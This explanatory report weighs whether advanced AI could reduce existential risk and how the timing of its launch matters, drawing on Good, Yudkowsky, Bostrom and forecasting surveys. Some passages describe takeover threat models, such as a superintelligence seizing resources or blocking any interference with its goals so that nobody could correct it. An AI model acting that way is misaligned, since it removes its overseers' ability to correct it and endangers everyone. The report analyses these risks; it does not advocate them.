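# Can advanced AI help humanity avoid self-destruction, and how does timing affect this?

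## The question and the three quantities that decide it

Advanced artificial intelligence might help protect humanity from dangers that humans create, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, but it might also destroy humanity. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that human survival depends on building very intelligent machines soon. Others reply that such machines are the greater danger, and that rushing to build them increases it. The dispute is partly about values, but much of the rest is about three quantities that nobody has measured well.

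### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples that leave survivors in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe.

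In this report, "advanced AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The border between the two is blurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not draw it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because his argument does not depend on where it falls.

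Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives several reasons to expect this to be hard, most of them from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so making a system more capable does not ensure that its goals are good. A pointless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is much easier to specify than human flourishing. Since resources help with nearly any goal, a superintelligence indifferent to people would still have reason to take what they need to live. These arguments are grounds for worry, but they do not establish a probability.

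Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but in some fields AI can now do things no human had managed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-open problems solved with AI since September. However, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle with other tasks, such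 as planning a wedding. Even so, AI has advanced a long way since 2022, when *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* dismissed systems such as GPT-3 as too limited to threaten humanity.

### Hazard rates and how they add up

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative risk, H. The probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H).

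Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. Over a century, H is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than 10 percent because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in the ninetieth year matters only if humanity has survived the first eighty-nine. The correction is negligible over short periods but becomes large over long ones.

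| Hazard rate | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |

Any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that humanity has a chance of an indefinitely long future only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep the cumulative risk, H, finite over all time. If a rate of 0.1 percent a year halved every century, H over all time would be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. The chance of ever suffering a catastrophe would be about 18 percent.

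Advocates of AI hope that it could lower the hazard rate and keep it low, which a treaty or a vaccine can do for only one danger at a time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that an early cut in the hazard rate improves the chance of survival to any later date more than an equal cut made later, because humanity lives more years at the lower rate. It also concludes that too little is known to draw up a real mortality table for the species. The figures in the table above illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

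### State risk and step risk

Developing advanced AI sooner would always be better if every danger worked like this. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes two ways danger builds up, and the difference explains why sooner may not be better.

A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. With nuclear arsenals, for example, each year brings some chance of war, and two years bring roughly twice the chance. A step risk, which some papers call transition risk, comes from making a change. The standard example is launching superintelligence. The danger ends once humanity has made the change and survived. Its size depends on how well people prepared, and waiting longer hardly affects it unless they use the time to prepare. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that there is always a reason to cut state risks as soon as possible, but no general presumption for or against postponing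 a step.

Moving faster therefore shortens humanity's exposure to state risk, but it may also raise the step risk by leaving less time for safety work. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch of superintelligence permanently removes it.

- Launch today with a step risk of 10 percent, and humanity survives with probability 90 percent.
- Wait fifty years while the step risk stays at 10 percent. Humanity reaches the launch with probability 95.1 percent and survives it with probability 90 percent, or 85.6 percent in all. The wait has only done harm.
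- Wait fifty years while safety work cuts the step risk to 2 percent. The overall chance is now 95.1 percent times 98 percent, about 93.2 percent, and waiting was right.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* states that people should want a risky transition that lowers state risk to come earlier, provided that coming earlier does not make the transition worse. Nearly everyone in the debate could accept this, but they disagree about whether coming earlier would make it worse.

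The scheme simplifies reality in at least two ways. First, Bostrom concedes in his 2026 paper that AI may arrive through a series of improvements and deployments rather than a single launch, though he expects the same trade-off to apply. Second, many of the dangers that AI is supposed to remove are themselves steps. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the best case for hurrying rests on future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, because the accumulated danger from asteroids, climate change and nuclear war is too small to justify a rush. For dangers that are steps, the important question is whether advanced AI arrives before or after them.

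### The three quantities

The made-up case needed three inputs, and the argument about timing keeps returning to them.

The *background hazard* is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from everything other than advanced AI. Humanity faces this risk during each year it delays launching advanced AI, so a higher background hazard makes the best launch date earlier. If the hazard were zero, survival alone would give no reason to launch while safety work was still making AI safer.

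The *step risk of advanced AI* is the chance that launching it ends in existential catastrophe. A higher step risk usually makes the best launch date later, because safety work has more danger to remove. If a year of research eliminates a tenth of the remaining danger, it lowers a step risk of 50 percent by five percentage points, but a step risk of 2 percent by only 0.2 points. If no amount of work can reduce the step risk, it is not a reason to launch later, though it may be a reason never to launch.

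The *safety progress rate* is how fast the step risk falls for each year of further safety work. Bostrom finds in his models that very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch. When progress is very fast, a short delay removes most of the danger, so waiting longer adds little. When it is very slow, delay barely reduces the danger. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates, where the work takes years but makes the launch substantially safer.

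Small changes in these inputs can reverse the advice. A note from the foundation Open Philanthropy, *differential technological development some early thinking*, considers a case in which twenty years of research would halve a 5 percent risk from AI, a reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year. The background hazard, taken from a conference survey, was about 0.16 points a year, so speeding AI up came out slightly safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that safety work removes about one percentage point a year. With that figure in Open Philanthropy's calculation, delay comes out much safer. Neither rate of progress was measured, and Open Philanthropy said it had little confidence in the survey either.

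The safety progress rate doesn't have to be constant either, so the value of an extra year depends on how people use it. Progress may slow once researchers have solved the easy problems, or speed up as more people join the field or as the systems they study become more like the advanced AI they want to make safe. The rate could even be negative for a while. If computer chips keep improving during a delay, advanced AI could arrive more abruptly when it does come (a "hardware overhang"), and a war in the meantime could leave governments less careful.

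### Could AI help, and is earlier help worth more?

Whether advanced AI could lower existential risk is a separate question from whether it is better to have that help sooner, but people often answer yes to the second because they answered yes to the first.

Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. The help might be uneven. Open Philanthropy thought that biological weapons might become much less dangerous after advanced AI, while nuclear weapons kept much of their destructive power. Weaker systems might also do some of this work, in which case the step risk of superintelligence should not be weighed against those benefits.

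Someone can accept all of that and still prefer to wait. In an example from Open Philanthropy, advanced AI is due in 2050 and a dangerous new manufacturing technology in 2060. Bringing the AI forward by a few years would not reduce that danger, because the protection would have been in place anyway. Earlier help is worth more only if the danger is already present or would otherwise arrive first, and only if hurrying adds no more step risk than the risk it removes.

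### Better for whom?

The answer also depends on whose lives count. Under the person-affecting standard, only effects on people who already exist matter, while under the impersonal standard all lives count, including those of possible future people.

Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the step risk by one percentage point. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, that prevents 80 million deaths in expectation. Bostrom puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. If a successful superintelligence would have saved even a quarter of those people, the delay does more harm than good by the person-affecting standard. By the impersonal standard, the one-point reduction applies to every life that might ever be lived, so the 620 million deaths still count but are few in comparison. The main drawback of the delay is then ten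 years of background hazard. At 0.01 percent a year, that adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, far less than the one point the delay removes, so the delay is clearly justified.

So people who agree on every number can still reach different answers if they use different standards. In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standard. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom refusing surgery is not safe either because the disease will eventually kill. The comparison fits an individual much better than a species, which does not age and whose background risk of extinction may be far lower than any person's risk of death. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for another occasion, and a note on the paper's online version warns that choosing the best date overall would mean weighing important factors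 the paper does not cover.

However, the person-affecting standard does not always favour speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the 2014 book, observes that once living people have a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other route, they too have much to lose from a catastrophe and should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

### What the evidence can settle

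None of the three quantities can be measured through repeated trials. Ord told Fitch that estimating a one percent chance precisely might take a thousand trials, and no further trials are possible after an existential catastrophe. Philosophical argument can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, but it can't supply rates. Forecasters estimate rates, though nobody can yet check them against outcomes, and the historical record comes only from a world without advanced AI. Experiments and deployed systems provide real measurements of how much AI helps, on tasks much smaller than preventing a war. Staff at AI laboratories can measure how much AI speeds up research, but it is harder to observe whether the results make a superintelligence safer. Mathematical models calculate launch dates from their inputs and can't make those inputs more accurate. Past attempts to slow or steer a technology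 show what governments and companies have managed so far, which is weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed the danger was close.

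## The argument for building advanced AI early

The first well-known argument for building advanced AI early came from I. J. Good, who had helped break German codes during the Second World War. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what later writers call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.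 The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility.

The opening sentence doesn't name the danger, but Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which seemed too complex for people to solve unaided. Good's earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes the help he expected. Machines would give political and economic advice, partly to repair damage they had caused, such as overpopulation once disease disappeared and unemployment once robots took over simple work. Good wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, because several might come into conflict. He predicted that if America and the Soviet Union each built one, the two machines would confer and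 join together, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

This explains why such a machine might be useful, but not why humanity would die without it or why it had to be built early. Good also said in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

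Good later came to doubt his opening sentence. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography of himself to accompany an award from a computing society. Barrat, who obtained a copy from Good's assistant, reports that Good now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, whereas in 1962 he had expected the machines to end the rivalry between states. The note is only a few lines long and doesn't develop the point, but it reveals a weakness in the 1965 argument. That argument works only if the first machine is docile, and builders who are racing each other have less time to make sure it is.

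### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added a danger and a deadline to Good's argument. The danger was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and might be able to copy themselves. In an online discussion, *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), he argued that military nanotechnology would overwhelm any defence and that deterrence would fail. Compared with nuclear weapons, it could be developed with less warning, would give a greater advantage to a country that struck first, and would bring greater gains when used. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close might attack before the rival finished.

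The deadline came from Yudkowsky's estimates, in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), of when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at about 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at about 2040. On that schedule nanotechnology would come first, and he expected it to lead to the world's destruction. He thought money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, so a deliberate project might finish between 2005 and 2010. He thought uploading was too far off to be developed before nanotechnology.

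Yudkowsky did not think AI was safe either. When a correspondent doubted that humanity would survive it, he replied in *The next 100 months* (1999) that he would put the probability of survival between 10 and 60 percent. He was therefore urging people to hurry toward something he thought had at least a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster. That makes sense only if the alternative is even worse. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 90 percent risk of destroying humanity and AI a 60 percent risk, and that a successful AI removes the danger from nanotechnology. Building AI first then gives humanity a 40 percent chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 10 percent times 40 percent, or 4 percent.

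Another participant, who signed himself den Otter, thought superintelligence was the greater danger, not nanotechnology as Yudkowsky believed. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he described nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and a superintelligence as something far beyond human control. His own plan was to escape into space and delay superintelligence until he could become one himself, which would have done little to help anyone else. His comparison of the two dangers was still a fair challenge. In the message den Otter was replying to, Yudkowsky predicted a nanotechnological war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. No such war has happened, so anyone who had built a superintelligence to meet that deadline would have taken an enormous risk to escape a danger that hadn't arrived.

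### Bostrom's ordering argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument a form that doesn't depend on particular dates. It can be set out as follows:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its danger at some point.
2. Once it exists, superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
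3. The risk of building superintelligence is the same whenever humanity builds it.
4. So if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces one danger. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both.
5. Humanity should therefore build superintelligence as soon as possible.

Bostrom states the first two premises outright but not the third, that the risk doesn't depend on the date. He comes closest in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), which says that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. An example shows that the argument needs something like the third premise.

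Suppose the other technology carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe, AI carries a 10 percent risk whenever it is built, and a successful AI completely removes the other risk. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10 percent. If AI comes second, humanity survives both with probability 80 percent times 90 percent, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent and AI should come first.

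Now suppose that AI carries a 30 percent risk today, but that safety work done while waiting would cut this to 5 percent. Building AI first carries a total risk of 30 percent. Building it second gives an 80 percent chance of surviving the other technology and then a 95 percent chance of surviving AI, which is a 76 percent chance of surviving both and a total risk of 24 percent. Building AI second is now safer, although the other technology is as dangerous as before.

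| Risk from AI | Total risk if AI comes first | Total risk if AI comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at any date | 10% | 28% |
| 30% now, 5% after waiting | 30% | 24% |

In general, let n be the risk from the other technology, a₁ the risk from AI if it comes first, and a₂ the risk from AI if it comes second. AI should come second if a₁ − a₂ is greater than n(1 − a₂). The first quantity is how much waiting reduces the risk from AI, and the second is how much risk it adds from the other technology. In the example, waiting removes 25 percentage points of risk from AI and adds 19 points from the other technology.

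Bostrom concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If taking care requires time, these two goals conflict, and someone has to decide how much delay to accept for the sake of care.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

Yudkowsky came to think that haste had been a serious mistake, and he describes the change in two essays from 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls that he was already planning to build AI as fast as possible when he noticed the danger from nanotechnology. He kept the plan and took the danger as a new reason for it. That doesn't refute his 1999 argument, but it suggests that he would have examined it harder if it had been an argument for stopping.

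Until late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended building AI without complete knowledge as a reasonable risk. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains that he stopped after looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He saw that his ignorance had made the risk look reasonable, because someone who doesn't know what can go wrong can't estimate how much harm that ignorance will do. He resolved not to proceed until he knew that it was safe.

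If he was right about this, the risk from AI does depend on when it is built, since later builders can know more if researchers use the time well.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, challenged the new position in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design to work on. He also expected a full solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for the solution would probably lose to a group that didn't. He believed someone was going to launch a superintelligence, and he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building it sooner with a plan that ends badly.

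If Legg is right to doubt that researchers can make advanced AI safe without a concrete design, a delay is most useful once they have something close to it to study. Two years of waiting with near-superintelligent systems available might then achieve far more than twenty years of waiting would have in 1999. His worry about losing the race suggests that the value of a delay also depends on who is deciding. Bostrom's argument assumes that humanity chooses the order as if it were one person, but a single team that stops work may hardly change the date and may only let someone less careful launch first.

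Waiting could also make AI more dangerous. If nanotechnology arrives first, *The Plan to Singularity* proposes, as a fallback, using it to build extremely powerful computers and run a crude AI that makes up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. Yudkowsky hoped this might rescue humanity. But nanotechnology could then also let people build a superintelligence they understand less well than one they had to design carefully. In that case a₂ would be higher than a₁, and the argument for building AI first would be stronger than Bostrom made it.

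### Will someone build superintelligence anyway?

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could stop either technology. He wrote in *The next 100 months* that profit and idealism were driving both forward, and that both would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it alone. He thought people could choose which to steer towards but couldn't slow down.

Yudkowsky now wants an immediate worldwide halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for one, arguing that superintelligence built with methods like today's would cause human extinction. A review in India's World describes their proposal as a treaty under which governments would monitor clusters of AI chips as they now monitor nuclear facilities. MIRI has drafted an agreement of this kind. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would ban the development of superintelligence, require monitoring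 of any AI training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and prohibit runs above 10²⁴.

Yudkowsky's reasoning is much the same as in 1999, but his estimates of the risks have changed. He then thought that nanotechnology meant almost certain death and that AI gave humanity some chance. He now thinks that AI built with present methods means almost certain death, and that no other danger could justify building it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent can accept his reasoning and still reject the ban.

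*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as partial precedents for a ban. The speaker acknowledges that a treaty to stop superintelligence would not be a normal one. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that a significant fraction of the world's economy now goes into making AI more capable, while investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses. The website uses this contrast to show why AI is an unusually pressing threat, but it is also a reason to expect a ban on AI to be harder to achieve than a ban on germ weapons.

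Bostrom's argument can hold even if superintelligence is not inevitable. Suppose building AI carries a 30 percent risk at any date but, if it goes well, removes a 20 percent risk from other technology. If humanity never builds superintelligence, it faces only the 20 percent risk, so abstaining is safest. But if humanity holds back now and someone builds it later anyway, the total risk is 44 percent. Building AI first is therefore safer if the chance of someone building it later is above about 42 percent. If AI carried only a 10 percent risk, building it first would be safer than never building it, because it would remove a larger risk than it added. Whether superintelligence is coming anyway therefore matters most to people who think it is more dangerous than the risks it would remove.

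A ban could also be temporary. MIRI's draft aims to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which leaves open the possibility of building it later. A thirty-year ban would be a long delay, and it would be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make AI much safer.

Good's 1998 note raises a problem for the argument that superintelligence should be built quickly because it is inevitable. People usually think it is inevitable because companies and countries are competing to build it. But competition also makes it less likely that the winner will have taken great care, so the evidence that superintelligence is coming anyway is also evidence that the risk of launching it early is high.

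### Would it bring the other dangers sooner?

Bostrom's 2003 paper itself contains an objection to the idea that superintelligence would protect humanity from nanotechnology. He expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee, including advanced nanotechnology and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Building AI first would therefore bring these technologies much sooner, with a superintelligence present.

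Whether building AI first is safer depends on how dangerous other technologies are once AI exists. In the example where AI carries a 10 percent risk at any date, building it first gave a total risk of 10 percent because the other technology's risk fell from 20 percent to zero. If AI only halves that 20 percent risk, the total is 19 percent, still below the 28 percent for building AI second. If AI raises it to 30 percent, the total is 37 percent and AI should come second. So when AI's own risk is the same at any date, building it first is safer if it makes the other technology even slightly less dangerous.

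In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that it would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. To illustrate, suppose human researchers would need ten years to develop the defences, with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The cumulative risk would be about 18 percent. If a superintelligence did the work in one year, the risk would be about 2 percent. This assumes that the yearly danger stays the same when technology advances faster and that defences speed up as much as weapons do.

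The argument also depends on a defence being possible. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought shields against military nanotechnology were unrealistic. If he was right, better research wouldn't be enough, and the only protection would be to stop people from making or using the weapons. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to do this, because it would quite possibly have no rivals and could block any attempt to interfere with its goals. But he also warned that programmers might accidentally give it the wrong goal, or that its creators might build it to serve only themselves. If it were powerful enough to stop everyone else from building weapons, nobody could correct it afterwards. A weaker system would be easier to correct but might offer much less protection.

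The argument also treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single event. In 2003 Bostrom thought the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If it takes years, there could be a long period when AI can help someone design a weapon but can't stop them from using it. Humanity would then have faster weapons research without the protection that was supposed to justify building AI first. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more during that period depends on the technology and on who has access to the best systems.

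### Order and speed

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that superintelligence should come before the other dangerous technology. As in Open Philanthropy's example, speeding up AI helps only if it would change the order. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI, so speeding up AI seemed essential. AI has since made great progress, while the self-copying weapons he feared still do not exist, so superintelligence may arrive first even if no one speeds it up.

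Nuclear weapons are a different case because AI can no longer come before them. The reason to hurry is instead a state risk, the chance of nuclear war in each year that humanity waits. Bostrom's 2026 paper models how long to wait, which the order of inventions doesn't settle.

Another way to get the order right, for technologies that don't exist yet, is to slow down the dangerous technology instead of speeding up AI. This approach is known as differential technological development. In 1999 Yudkowsky ruled it out because he thought nobody could suppress nanotechnology for long. He now proposes that governments suppress AI, which has far more money behind it than nanotechnology had then. If governments could do that, they could probably also have slowed nanotechnology, and his original reason for rushing to build AI would have been much weaker.

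## Forecasts and historical evidence on the size of the dangers

Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes give humanity almost no reason to hurry. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to calculate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. It does not add up known threats because any list might leave something out. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten. If survival is counted from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, a one-in-ten chance corresponds to a rate of 1 in 870,000, or about 0.0001 percent, a year.

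Only species that have survived can make this calculation, which might make it worthless. If scientists take a very long time to appear, every species that has them will have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this concern with several models of how long scientists take to appear. In the simplest model, where they appear by chance, correcting for the bias raises the limit by at most a factor of about two, because the few species that produce scientists in a very dangerous world do so early and have short records, whereas humanity's is long. The method fails if science needs a nearly fixed period of close to 200,000 years to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

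The limit doesn't cover dangers that earlier people never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years.

### What eighty years without nuclear war can support

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Humanity would have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war if the risk were 1 percent a year, and a 92 percent chance if it were 0.1 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate, which is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ tenfold. A common rule of thumb sets the upper limit on the yearly risk at three divided by the number of years without the event, which here is almost 4 percent.

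Near misses seem to offer more evidence, but estimates based on them depend less on the number of incidents than on the chance that each would have led to nuclear war, which nobody can measure. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was a false alarm. If there were ten such incidents in eighty years, and each had a 2 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the average hazard was 0.25 percent a year. At 10 percent each it was 1.25 percent, and at 0.2 percent each it was 0.025 percent. People can disagree about whether Petrov's decision shows how close the world came to war or that a safeguard worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, about a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes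 a team that found adjustments for near misses "very subjective". Some forecasters added that governments may have kept other near misses secret.

Survivors also see a biased sample, because nobody is left to count a crisis that ended in extinction. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. After eighty years, about 450 still have people, and all of those people see a history with no such war. The bias is much smaller for wars that leave most people alive, since the survivors would know about the war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real evidence that survivable nuclear wars are not very frequent, but it is almost no evidence about the chance of a war that kills everyone.

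### The 2022 tournament

Because there is so little history to go on, the main estimates come from judgement. The largest early effort was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, compared reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

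In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts' median forecasts for the risk from all causes by 2100 were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, while superforecasters' were 9 percent and 1 percent. The medians by cause are below, with "experts" meaning specialists in that particular danger. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, which Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The organisers kept those questions out of the team discussions so that nobody would write down ideas for weapons.

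| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI five times as likely to cause extinction. By their figures, roughly one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would cause extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. Killing everyone is hard because a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all people across every environment they live in, as the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* points out. Forecasters noted that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and would probably spare remote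 islands and the Arctic. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that a global war would.

So most of the nuclear danger that advanced AI might remove comes from wars that humanity would survive. Preventing those wars would still be an enormous benefit by the person-affecting standard, but would do much less to lower existential risk.

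In the persuasion part of the tournament, four months of discussion with money at stake did not materially move either group toward the other, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

### Newer forecasts for nuclear war and epidemics

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Experts thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. They gave such an invasion a 25 percent chance by 2030.

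The experts also thought six ordinary policies would together halve the risk. The two they favoured most were a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states and regular reviews of safeguards against accidental launch. Neither needs advanced AI. But they gave each only a 15 percent chance of happening, so the obstacle was getting governments to act, and it's not obvious that better AI would remove it.

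Forecasts suggest that AI could raise the risk of human-caused epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and a 1.5 percent chance if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a simple model. If AI let an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent.

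The experts' conditional forecast implied that they should multiply their estimate by five once o3 passed the test. The next survey suggests that people don't do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of a different group in the second half of 2025. It used a slightly broader definition, and the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The median fell to 0.2 percent after respondents learned that AI had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial.

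Safeguards also made a large difference to these forecasts. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Forecasts of the danger from AI

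The best recent figures on AI come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel. In May and June 2026, panel members gave forecasts for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. In mathematics, AI's results since September already look like more than an assistant's work, so the slow scenario may be becoming less likely.

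The panel also estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause, which helps show whether the experts expected AI to reduce other dangers. In the rapid scenario, the median total was 15 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, experts attributed roughly 30 percent of the total to AI, so an AI risk of 2 percent implies a total near 7 percent and again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. If the experts had expected very capable AI to remove most other dangers, the risk from other causes should have been much smaller in the rapid scenario. The subtraction is rough, because medians don't add up neatly and some respondents may have counted an AI-provoked nuclear war under AI, but it gives no sign that the panel expected a large protective effect.

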